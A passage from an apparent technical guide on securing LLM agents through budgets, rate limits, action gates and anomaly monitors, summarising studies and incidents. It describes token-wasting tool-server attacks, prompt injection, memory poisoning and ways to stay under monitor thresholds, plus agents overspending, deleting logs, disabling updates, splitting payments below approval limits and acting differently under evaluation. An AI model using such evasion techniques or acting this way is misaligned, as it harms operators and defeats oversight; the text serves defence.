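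1. Before the work begins, the surrounding software loads a fixed plan of subtasks, which the agent can't add to.
2. Each subtask receives one token allowance, based on what similar work used in normal runs.
3. When the agent finishes a subtask, the software checks the business records before it releases the next one. It doesn't rely on the agent's own report.
4. If the agent runs out of tokens or hits certain faults, it can draw on a recovery pool that all the subtasks share and nothing can refill.

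With four subtasks of 20,000 tokens each and a recovery pool of 30,000, the whole job can use at most 110,000 tokens, however often the agent retries. This limits the company's spending, but an attacker can still use up the allowance, and the job may go unfinished. The design also needs a plan for each type of task and records that the software can check. These are easier to provide for paying invoices than for open-ended research.

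Stopping an agent at a limit can cause errors. If the agent pays an invoice and runs out of budget before recording the payment, it may pay the invoice again in the next session. The operator can avoid this by reserving enough budget for both steps before the agent starts the first.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a tool that keeps failing. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, suggests putting each tool behind its own breaker and limiting the number of steps the agent can take. A breaker has three states:

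- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. After a set number, such as five in a minute, it opens.
- Open: the breaker refuses every call without running it. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open.
- Half-open: the breaker lets one test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

This cycle suits a temporary fault, such as an accounting system that is down for ten minutes. If the breaker opened because of suspicious payments, a successful test call would show only that the bank's system was working, so a person should investigate before closing the breaker. Breakers also do not stop a loop in which every call succeeds, such as two automatic mailboxes replying to each other.

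### Two runaway agents in 2026

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report on AI risks by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case behind that headline, which involved no attacker. A financial-services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger. When the agent encountered a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept retrying the correction, making more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.

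The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so a limit of 200 calls an hour would have kept the bill below $700. A circuit breaker might have stopped the agent sooner if it counted the formatting tool's failures.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which counting calls would have been much less useful. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS cloud account and asked it to scan a hobbyist computer network by a deadline. The agent rented five 48-processor machines and other services, then repeated the set-up several times. About a day later, AWS charged the operator $6,531.30, but afterwards reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. A few calls caused most of the charges, so the operator needed a limit on the size of machine the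 agent could rent.

A spending alert would probably have come too late, because AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. That delay is added to T in the formula above. AWS's activity log records the rental of a machine within minutes, so InfoQ recommends setting alerts on that event instead of on the bill.

Operators should also check whether a provider's "budget" stops spending. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker found a forgotten API key and sent more than 60,000 requests. The charges passed both the customer's $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap. The service that accepts the key has to enforce the limit, because the attacker used the key without going through an agent and would have bypassed any limit in the agent's own software.

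### A tool that wastes the agent's budget

An attacker can run up an agent's costs without making it fail. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious tool server connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The server changes only the text that the agent reads about the tool and its progress, so a job that should take one call appears to need several, each with a long output from the model. The server still returns the correct result at the end.

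Earlier attacks of this kind mostly tried to make a model write one very long response. A limit of M tokens per response (16,384 in these tests) contains these attacks, but an agent that produces n responses can still use up to nM tokens.

Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to refine the wording of the attack, then tested it on six models in a simulated environment. The table shows results for 261 requests from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks. The last column includes only cases where the agent both wasted tokens as intended and completed the task.

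| Model | Output tokens, honest tool | Output tokens, malicious tool | Increase | Tasks completed, honest tool | Attack worked and task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
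| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

On a second set of 203 requests, the largest increase was 658 times, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The multiples are so large partly because the ordinary tasks used so few tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 60 cents, which is easy to overlook on one task. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would pay $6,000 a day instead of perhaps $60.

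The attack also slowed harmless work that other users were running on the same computers, by 35% to 66%. Energy use rose by roughly 100 to 560 times, and the share of GPU memory holding the models' working context rose from below 1% in most cases to between 35% and 74%.

Four kinds of defence did poorly at stopping the attack:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Input filter that looks for unnatural text | Ineffective, because the attack's text scored well within the normal range |
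| Output monitors: the model checking itself, and two safety models reading the whole record | Flagged fewer than 3% of attacks |
| Token cap for each session | Limited the cost, but the attack still worked on most models |
| Limit on tool calls | Limited the cost, but the attack still worked on most models |

The input filter was simple, so the result doesn't show how a classifier trained on injected instructions would do. The two safety models check for dangerous content, which a long but harmless output doesn't contain. The caps limited the waste, but the attack adapted by using most of the remaining allowance.

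Tight limits can still make the attack barely worth the effort. An agent that only looks up dates could manage with two model responses of 500 tokens each, or 1,000 output tokens in total, but one that writes code or long reports needs far more. All the tasks in the experiment were short and used a single tool, so the results may not apply to long jobs, which normally cost more and give the attacker more opportunities.

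### Fast theft and slow theft

The same arithmetic applies to stolen data. Suppose the company holds 10,000 supplier records, and the agent can read 100 immediately and then 20 an hour. An attacker who controls the agent needs (10,000 − 100) / 20 = 495 hours, or about three weeks, to read them all. Without the limit, reading them might take minutes. If the security team stops the agent after two hours, the attacker has at most 140 records, so the team knows it will have to warn no more than 140 suppliers.

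An attacker who wants only the ten largest suppliers' bank details can still take them in the first minute. A patient attacker can read 20 records an hour without reaching the limit, and the count will look like a busy agent's. A second limit over a longer period helps. At 1,000 records a month, stealing all 10,000 records would take ten months, but the agent's legitimate work has to fit within the same allowance.

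Rate controls are weakest against a single destructive call. Deleting the whole supplier database counts as one call, just as reading one invoice does. An operator can set a limit of zero on dangerous tools unless a person approves the call, but the limit then works as an action gate rather than a rate control.

### Bursts and large teams

Legitimate agents often work in bursts. If the accounts-payable agent has thirty invoices to pay every Monday morning, a bucket with b = 5 and r = 10 delays the last one by two and a half hours. The operator can increase the burst capacity to shorten this delay, and can then also reduce the refill rate. In the table, each payment is still capped at £500.

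| Burst capacity | Refill per hour | Wait for the thirtieth payment | Largest loss in 2 hours | Largest loss in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 hours | £12,500 | £122,500 |
| 30 | 10 | None | £25,000 | £135,000 |
| 30 | 1 | None | £16,000 | £27,000 |

The last setting suits this company best unless it can reliably detect an attack within two hours. It lets the agent pay Monday's invoices immediately and still limits the loss if nobody notices a problem until Tuesday. In an unusual week, a clerk could raise the limit for a few hours, but the agent should not be able to change it.

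Large teams of agents need a total limit as well as individual ones. Suppose 100 agents share $500 to process a backlog of documents. If each one gets $5, those with difficult documents will run out before they finish, while others will have money left over. The operator could instead keep the money in a common pool, lend each agent $1 at a time, and take back what it doesn't use. The team still can't spend more than $500. A limit of, say, $25 per agent would keep a faulty or compromised one from emptying the pool.

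The number of times agents can hand over a task also needs a limit. ASD's ACSC describes a scenario in which a small flaw makes agents repeatedly replan and pass unclear subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. This can happen even if no single agent is unusually busy. The limit would stop it early, and the software could then send the task to a person, along with a record of which agents had already tried it.

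## Anomaly controls: detecting unusual behaviour

Anomaly controls look for changes in an agent's behaviour, often using a baseline that describes what the agent normally does. For example, a thief who controls the accounts-payable agent can read 20 supplier records an hour without breaking a limit of 20. But if most of those suppliers have no invoices due, someone could notice the change in the agent's behaviour.

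### From log to response

Suppose the agent looks up 72 supplier records during Monday's session. A simple statistical monitor would handle this in five steps.

1. Record events. The surrounding software logs every model call, tool call and tool result, with the time and the agent's identity.
2. Extract features. A program turns the log into numbers, such as records read, payments made and the share of payments that go to new accounts.
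3. Set a baseline. In earlier Monday sessions, the agent read 40 records on average, with a standard deviation of 8.
4. Compute a score. The monitor measures how many standard deviations (σ) today's number (x) is from the average (μ): z = (x − μ) / σ = (72 − 40) / 8 = 4.
5. Respond. The score is above the operator's threshold of 3, so the monitor alerts a clerk and slows the agent down.

A monitor can detect unusual behaviour only if the log records it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes logging built into the agent's software from logging that intercepts traffic at tools, gateways or the operating system. Built-in logging can capture the agent's plans and memory, which interception usually misses, but interception doesn't require changes to the agent's code. ASD's ACSC recommends running agents where they can't write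 to the logs, which would stop a hijacked agent from erasing the evidence.

Features can also describe the order of events. For the accounts-payable agent, "read email, look up invoice, pay" is an ordinary sequence, while "read email, edit supplier record, pay" should be rare even though each step is permitted.

### Four ways to judge behaviour

| Method | How it decides | What it could catch | Main weakness |
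|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Matches events against patterns that a person wrote | A payment within an hour of a change to the supplier's account number | Misses patterns nobody thought of |
| Statistical baseline | Measures the distance from past behaviour | Nearly twice the usual number of records read | Flags legitimate changes, such as year-end work |
| Learned sequence model | Compares the steps with examples of normal and attacked runs | An email followed by several steps that serve its sender | Depends on how closely the examples resemble real attacks |
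| Check against the stated task | Asks a model whether the steps serve the user's request | Reading payroll files while paying invoices | May accept a harmful step that fits the request |

Fixed rules don't require a record of an agent's past behaviour. *AgentSpy* (2026) applies them to system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, so the same rules work for any agent. Rules and baselines can also use token counts, which matters because the safety models that Zhou and colleagues tested almost never flagged attacks that waste tokens.

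An action gate can use a behavioural baseline to block actions instead of raising alerts. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records legitimate runs, including where each value in a tool call came from, and blocks any action that doesn't match them.

Learned models can find attacks that simple counts miss. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small sequence model on *AgentDrift* (2026), their collection of 12,536 synthetic runs. For each step, the model receives the tool call, the agent's stated reasoning, the result, and whether the call involves a recipient outside the user's known contacts. On the test set, it caught 98.5% of successful attacks and flagged 1.5% of ordinary runs. It also flagged 2.9% of harmless runs written to look suspicious, but none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection.

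A simpler classifier, based on six features such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients, caught 57.9% of the same attacks. The gap was widest when the agent obeyed the attacker for only a step or two and then returned to its task. The simpler classifier caught 11.1% of those cases, compared with 98.6% for DriftNet. DriftNet also labels the step where the attack entered and the steps it corrupted, so a clerk could see which payments to recall.

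These results may overstate performance on real agents. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated all the runs, and each has only 3 to 11 steps. Runs can be classified with 86% accuracy from their invented user and organisation alone, so DriftNet may have learned some quirks of the data.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested a detector that used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths. Its AUC was 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. With new tasks, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the detector had partly memorised which tools each task used. Adding the content of tool calls and results raised it to 0.92.

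Even with access to the content, Zavrak's detector caught just 37% of attacks that changed only a tool call's arguments. One such attack is putting a false account number in an otherwise normal payment. Checking the number against the account on file would be far more reliable than looking for unusual behaviour.

### A layer modelled on fraud detection

Banks rarely judge a card payment in isolation. They also consider what the customer did beforehand and whether the recipient is new. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, apply this approach to agents. Before each sensitive action, their software computes 42 features in five groups:

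- Prompt (11 features): for example, length and suspicious keywords.
- Session (8): retries, refused actions and changes of subject.
- Tool (6): the proposed tool and whether it suits the request.
- Context (6): untrusted content and sensitive files.
- Trajectory (11): patterns across steps, such as rising risk, bursts of risky calls, a new email recipient, or an outside message soon after a sensitive file was read.

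XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, turns these features into a risk score. The software allows the action if the score is below a lower threshold and blocks it if the score reaches an upper threshold. If the score is between the two, it restricts the agent, for example by disabling powerful tools or asking for confirmation.

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 interactions from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. They scored each interaction at several points during its course. Precision is the share of alerts that flag actual attacks. The last column gives the time per check.

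| Detector | Precision | Detection rate per check | Attacks stopped before harm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Classifier on the current prompt | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Classifier on the last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Fraud-style layer | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The layer stopped 92% of attacks despite a detection rate of 66% because it had several chances to catch each one. The test also counted the harmless opening steps of an attack as cases to detect, which lowered the detection rate. The layer takes 4.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough to run before every tool call.

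Yu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. If half of the checks came from attacks, a precision of 0.90 and a detection rate of 0.66 would mean that the layer flagged about 7% of harmless checks, a high rate for an agent that makes dozens of calls in a session.

The test data resemble real deployments only loosely. The attacks follow four templates, and three closely match individual trajectory features. For example, one template reads a sensitive file and then emails an outsider, and one feature measures the gap between those two events. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers of single prompts did badly because of the way the dataset was designed. In a separate comparison, removing the trajectory features cut the share of attacks stopped from 94% to 76%, but this doesn't show how useful those features would be against attackers who don't follow the templates.

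### Connecting decisions to system events

An agent's own log may record only that it ran a script. The operating system's log may show a process opening a private key and connecting to an unfamiliar address, but not why. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, a system that links the two kinds of log. In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions, one agent wrote a script, and another ran a process that sent the private key to the attacker. AScope connected these events into one path.

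It first matches agent messages and tool calls with process, file and network events by time. A language model marks sensitive items in the text, such as passwords. Each event then gets a weight that depends on the sensitivity of the data, the type of operation and whether the destination is trusted. The score of a path is

w₁γ^(t − t₁) + w₂γ^(t − t₂) + … + wₙγ^(t − tₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of event i, tᵢ is its time, t is the time of the last event, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older events count less. A second language model then examines the highest-scoring paths. It checks whether the actions fit the user's task, whether sensitive data went to an untrusted destination, and whether anything gained privileges it shouldn't have.

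The choice of γ affects how well the score detects attackers who wait between steps. Suppose γ is 0.9 per minute, reading the key has a weight of 5 and sending it has a weight of 8. If ten minutes pass between the two events, the score is 8 + 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 9.7. After an hour, the reading adds almost nothing. A γ closer to 1 would retain more of the reading's weight, but it would also retain more weight from unrelated events in long sessions.

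In the first of two tests, Cai and colleagues ran AScope on 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, which contain no operating-system events. They also ran AlignmentCheck, a simpler check against the stated task, on the same records with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks (98.6%), but AScope wrongly flagged 22.7% of the other runs, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. Some of those other runs contained failed injections, so the false-alarm rates could be lower in everyday work.

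The other test used ten attack scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, with full system records. AScope identified 55 of the 72 agents, processes, files and other items involved in the attacks, and wrongly flagged 2. It fully reconstructed 13 of the 23 attack paths. The same kind of model found only about 21% of the malicious items when given the raw logs without the reconstructed paths, so linking the events helped.

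The AgentDojo tasks are realistic in form, but every injection used the same fixed attack, and the test left out the system events that distinguish AScope from other monitors. The ten scenarios include those events but no ordinary sessions. As a result, neither test measures how often the complete system would interrupt harmless work.

AScope is also slow. It took 52 to 197 seconds, depending on the model, to analyse one scenario of about 2,000 log entries. An operator with 100,000 sessions of that size a day would need to run at least 60 analyses at once, around the clock.

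### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs accounts-payable agents for thousands of customers. It has 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are compromised. Its monitor flags 95% of the compromised sessions and 1% of the others.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours a day, which is more than ten full-time reviewers could cover. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alerts may also dismiss a real one. For half of the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless sessions.

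The next table applies published results to the same 100,000 sessions. Zavrak's rows use XGBoost on two collections of agent runs.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1,500 | 0.6% |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 7,100 | 0.1% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | 27,400 | 0.02% |
| AlignmentCheck | 98.6% | 9.8% | 9,800 | 0.1% |
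| AScope without system events | 98.6% | 22.7% | 22,700 | 0.04% |

These projections are rough because the test sets differ and none consists of ordinary customer traffic. The fraud-style layer's 90% precision would also fall sharply, to about 0.1% if attacks made up half of the checks in its test but only 1 in 10,000 in use.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them compromised. The detector finds 93 of the 100 compromised sessions and wrongly flags about 703 others, so about 12% of alerts are real. A monitor can therefore be reasonable for a few agents already under suspicion but unusable as an alarm for every agent.

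#### Combining signals

Requiring two monitors to agree can remove most false alerts if they make different mistakes. Suppose the company adds a second monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first.

| When the company raises an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the session | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either monitor flags it | 10.0 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
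| Both flag it, with independent errors | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Both flag it, and the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 9.0 | 200 | 4% |

The two monitors are unlikely to make independent errors if they use the same log. For example, a year-end audit involves more records, longer sessions and rarely used tools, so it could trigger alerts on several baselines at once. Combining a network monitor with a check against the clerk's request should work better, because the request would explain the unusual activity.

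### Matching the response to the evidence

A weak alert can justify a cheap response. Suppose pausing a compromised session saves £2,000 on average, but pausing a harmless one costs £25 in delayed work and staff time. Slowing a compromised session saves only £1,500, because the attacker can still do some damage, but slowing a harmless one costs £2. In the last row, the company slows every session that the first monitor flags and pauses those that an independent second monitor also flags.

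| Response | Loss avoided a day | Cost of false alarms a day | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause every flagged session | £19,000 | £25,000 | −£6,000 |
| Slow every flagged session | £14,250 | £2,000 | £12,250 |
| Slow first, pause if both agree | £18,760 | £2,230 | £16,530 |

Slowing the agent still leaves only 0.9% of alerts real, but it makes each false alert much less disruptive. Like any rate limit, it works against repeated payments or bulk reading of records but not against a single destructive call.

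Reducing permissions is a middle option. ASD's ACSC recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and lowering any trust score that other systems use. The accounts-payable agent could lose the right to pay new accounts and send attachments but continue to pay known suppliers. A clerk could restore those rights after checking the alert. The restriction would offer little protection if the agent could restore them itself.

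### Varied work and new agents

An agent's normal behaviour varies more than that of most software. ASD's ACSC notes that the same prompt can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and its surroundings change. Legitimate tasks, such as paying thirty invoices and investigating one disputed invoice, can also produce completely different logs. Zavrak cites a detector trained on 35,000 synthetic logs that flagged 66.7% of harmless cases.

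The operator can set a separate baseline for each type of task, but this leaves fewer examples for each one. Sanna recommends collecting at least 100 runs from a new model before deployment. An agent that pays invoices once a week would need almost two years to produce that many. The operator could build a baseline sooner by replaying old invoices in a sandbox, although these runs would not include every situation the agent will meet. Until a baseline exists, fixed rules and checks against the stated task can provide some protection because they need no history.

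### Baselines that move

A baseline can stop working when the model changes. Sanna collected 1,198 runs from six models, half of them with simulated backdoors. Detectors trained on one model's runs were 92.7% accurate on that model but only 49.2% on the others, no better than guessing. Training on runs from all six models, with the model's identity included as an input, raised accuracy to 90.6%.

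Timing differed most between models. Sanna notes that some of this difference may come from the providers' computers rather than the models, so moving the same model to faster machines might also make a baseline inaccurate. The order of actions and the links between them varied less, but did not separate attacks from normal work well enough on their own.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent when its model changes, discarding the old baseline, and building a new one before the agent resumes work. This is safe but can delay a company's payments to its suppliers. The company also has to know about the change, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers can alter a hosted model without changing its version name or address. Running a fixed set of test invoices every day could reveal such a change before it causes many alerts.

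Attackers can also shift a baseline. Suppose a dishonest supplier raises its invoices by 5% a week, and the monitor compares each invoice with the average of the last four weeks. No single increase looks unusual, but after a year a £1,000 invoice has grown to more than £12,000. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing current behaviour with a fixed, trusted reference. A company would still have to update that reference as its business grows, preferably after someone has reviewed the change.

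A similar method spreads an attack across one session. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) studies attacks in which every event scores below the alarm threshold, and defends against them by accumulating scores over the whole run. Simply adding the scores would eventually flag any long session, so a monitor can subtract the normal score k at each step:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

where sₜ is the score of step t and Sₜ is the running total. If harmless steps average 0.1 and the attacker's steps score 0.3, setting k to 0.1 gives a total of 2.0 after ten attack steps, even though no step comes near an individual threshold of 0.8. In practice, the operator would set k slightly above the harmless average, because otherwise random variation could push up the total in a long, ordinary session.

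### Large logs and late alerts

Each model call repeats the conversation so far, so twenty calls can put the same supplier email in the log twenty times. Storing the email once and referring to it afterwards saves space, but the log may still contain bank details the company must protect. Logging more detail doesn't always help. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because it correctly records a trusted agent taking these actions.

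Even a correct alert may come too late. Zavrak's detector needs the whole session before it can produce a result. Only four of the nine anomaly detection studies in the review by Wang and colleagues describe methods that can produce their main result while the agent is still working. *TrajAD* (2026) checks a run periodically and stops the agent before its next step if it finds a fault, but it cannot prevent anything the agent did before the check.

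An operator can sometimes delay the effect of an action instead of making the agent wait. If the accounts-payable agent queues payments and the bank receives them ten minutes later, even an analysis that takes 197 seconds can finish before the money leaves. The agent can keep working in the meantime, and a clerk who receives a real alert can cancel the payment rather than try to recover it.

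## Which controls address which threats

A control that stops one threat to an agent may do nothing about another. The table rates five kinds of control against each of the eight threats, using the accounts-payable agent as the example. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. "Prevents" means a well-built control can stop the harm before it happens, although it will miss some cases. "Limits" means the control caps the damage, and "detects" means it raises an alarm.

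| Threat | Input controls | Action gates | Data controls | Rate controls | Anomaly controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse by a user | Little effect: the request looks ordinary | Prevents: can require a second approver | Little effect: labels treat the clerk as trusted | Limits: caps the sum paid | Detects: a payee that no other clerk uses |
| Indirect prompt injection | Prevents: removes or flags hidden instructions | Prevents: blocks calls that don't fit the request | Prevents: keeps an emailed account number out of the payment tool | Limits: caps false payments | Detects: steps that serve the email's sender |
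| Data theft | Little effect: the fault is in what leaves | Prevents: blocks an export nobody requested | Prevents: checks who may receive the data | Limits: caps records read per hour | Detects: unusual reading |
| Harmful use of a permitted tool | Little effect: a forged invoice needs no instructions | Prevents: compares the account with the one on file | Prevents: blocks values from untrusted sources | Limits: caps each payment | Detects: weakly, as one payment looks like another |
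| Runaway consumption | Little effect: a loop needs no hostile text | Little effect: each call is acceptable alone | Little effect: nothing confidential leaves | Limits: caps spending | Detects: token use far above normal |
| Poisoned memory | Prevents: screens notes when the agent saves or retrieves them | Prevents: can refuse to save a note | Prevents: keeps the note's untrusted label | Limits: caps the payments that follow | Detects: only by comparing sessions |
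| Spread between agents | Prevents: screens messages for instructions, but not for false figures | Prevents: the treasury agent's gate checks the account again | Prevents: labels travel with the figures | Limits: caps shared budgets and hand-overs | Detects: needs linked logs |
| Harmful action on the agent's own initiative | Little effect: there is no hostile text | Prevents: blocks the act whatever its cause | Little effect: the agent used only trusted data | Limits: a daily total covers split payments | Detects: several payments just below the threshold |

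One attack can fall under several rows. If a hidden instruction causes data theft, for example, the marks for indirect prompt injection apply too, so an input filter may help after all.

Input controls have little effect on five of the eight threats because those five don't require hostile text. Rate controls limit the damage from all eight, except where a single call does all of it. Action gates have the strongest ratings in the table, but each "prevents" rating assumes that the gate receives the information it needs. Claude Code's gate let through most of the harmful actions in AmPermBench, partly because it often lacked information about who owned each job.

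### A permitted tool used harmfully

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need. The request contains no hidden instruction or false data, and nothing confidential leaves the company.

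A model judge that compares each call with the request would probably allow the deletion, because the user asked for it. An anomaly monitor might flag it, but only after the logs were gone. The key fact is that the insider who made the request doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. The software could limit the agent to the requester's own rights, or hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, as the agencies recommend. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends putting such checks in the systems that the agent's tools call, instead of relying on a model to decide what is allowed.

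Data controls prevent only part of this threat. If the accounts-payable agent pays a genuine invoice twice, the account number is trusted both times, so the labels allow both payments. A rule that checks whether the company has already paid the invoice would stop the second payment. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

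### Harm without an attacker

The agencies also give the example of an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. An input filter would not catch this because the agent's input contains nothing malicious.

An action gate that lets only administrators change update settings would stop the agent, but somebody has to think of that rule first. A model judge might not need a specific rule, but if it checks only whether the step serves the request, it may approve the change, because fewer restarts keep the system running longer.

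If the accounts-payable agent splits a payment to stay under the approval threshold, a daily payment limit for each supplier can stop it. An anomaly monitor could also check for split payments, but its baseline may be unreliable if it was recorded in tests, because agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, as ASD's ACSC warns.

### A false note that causes harm weeks later

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives an invented example of poisoned memory. A customer sends a helpdesk agent a PDF receipt containing an instruction, in microscopic text, to remember that one user's refunds above $500 need no verification. The agent saves this as a note. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund.

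The first session's log shows a routine ticket and the second shows a routine refund, so a monitor that examines one session at a time would probably miss the attack. To catch it, a monitor would have to connect the refund to the note and the note to the PDF. Chu cites a study in which fewer than 20% of the business deployments surveyed had any monitoring across sessions.

Prevention is easier than detection here. If the refund tool itself requires verification above $500, the note can't change that, and the refund fails even if nobody finds the note.

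### Seven layers and four time scales

Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security from January 2021 to April 2026 and sorted attacks and defences into a grid. The rows are seven layers of an agent system, and the columns show how long an attack takes to do harm after entering the system. The last column covers harm that isn't tied to sessions, either because the agent's behaviour drifts gradually or because a backdoor from training stays inactive until triggered.

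The survey identifies 15 classes of defence, such as sandboxing and human review. Each cell in the table shows how many of them are supposed to work in that case.

| Layer | Same model call | Same session | Later session | Drift or dormant backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and plans | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tools | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
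| Coordination between agents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside components, such as tool servers and software packages | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logs and accountability | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Seven of the 28 cells have no claimed defence. Three concern attacks on the model itself, including backdoors, that do harm after the first call. Two concern outside components that do harm in a later session, or that lie dormant or change gradually. The other two concern slow or dormant attacks on tools and on the way agents work together.

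#### What the count does not show

A count above zero doesn't mean that a defence works. The only defence listed for attacks through tools in a later session is human review, which Chu notes scales poorly. Some other entries are methods for interpreting a model's internal workings, and these can't yet explain a run of many steps.

Some controls may still help where the survey shows a zero. None of its 15 classes is a rate limit, yet a cap on payments limits the loss from a dormant backdoor as well as from a malicious email that arrived this morning. The survey also covers only published research, so it leaves out most of the controls that companies use in their products.

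The total of seven is uncertain. One person did all the sorting, and Chu doesn't claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper. Six other cells contain only one class of defence, so a few different sorting decisions could change the total. The survey also counts three of the seven cells as containing known attacks, but leaves out backdoors in the model, even though it describes several papers that demonstrate them.

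#### Where an attack starts and where it does harm

Chu argues for defences at every layer by proving that a control that reads only one layer's data can't detect an attack in another. The proof assumes that the attack changes nothing in the data the control reads. That is true of some attacks, but not of the refund attack, which starts in memory and ends in a tool call. A gate on refunds can stop the refund even though it can't find the false note, so the table at the start of the section gives action gates a "prevents" for poisoned memory.

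The survey also recommends sets of defences for seven kinds of attack. It doesn't test them, but they allow a rough check on the threat table.

| Attack | Proposed defences | Agreement with the threat table |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Separate instructions from data; filter tool results; use a sandbox; confirm irreversible actions | Agrees on input controls and action gates |
| Poisoned memory | Restrict who can write notes; require several sources to agree; record each note's origin; rank notes by trust | Agrees on checking notes and tracking their source |
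| Spread between agents | Sign messages; mix models from different families; monitor behaviour; isolate channels | Agrees on monitoring, but adds signing |
| Harm on the agent's own initiative | Log actions; build a baseline; detect drift; have people review irreversible actions | Agrees that input screening has no role |

Signing a message proves which agent sent it but not that the contents are true. If an accounts-payable agent passes on a false account number, its signature will still be valid.

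None of the seven sets includes a rate limit. Chu considers attacks on availability rare because attackers seldom choose agents as their main target to overload. But the ledger agent ran up a $50,000 bill without any attacker, so the rarity of such attacks is a weak reason to omit spending limits.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP publishes one list of risks for LLM applications and another for agents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced the agentic list in December 2025. The risks in this list correspond to the eight threats as follows.

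| Entry in the agentic list | Closest threat |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None; permissions address it |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | None; vetting of tools addresses it |
| Unexpected code execution | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Memory and context poisoning | Poisoned memory |
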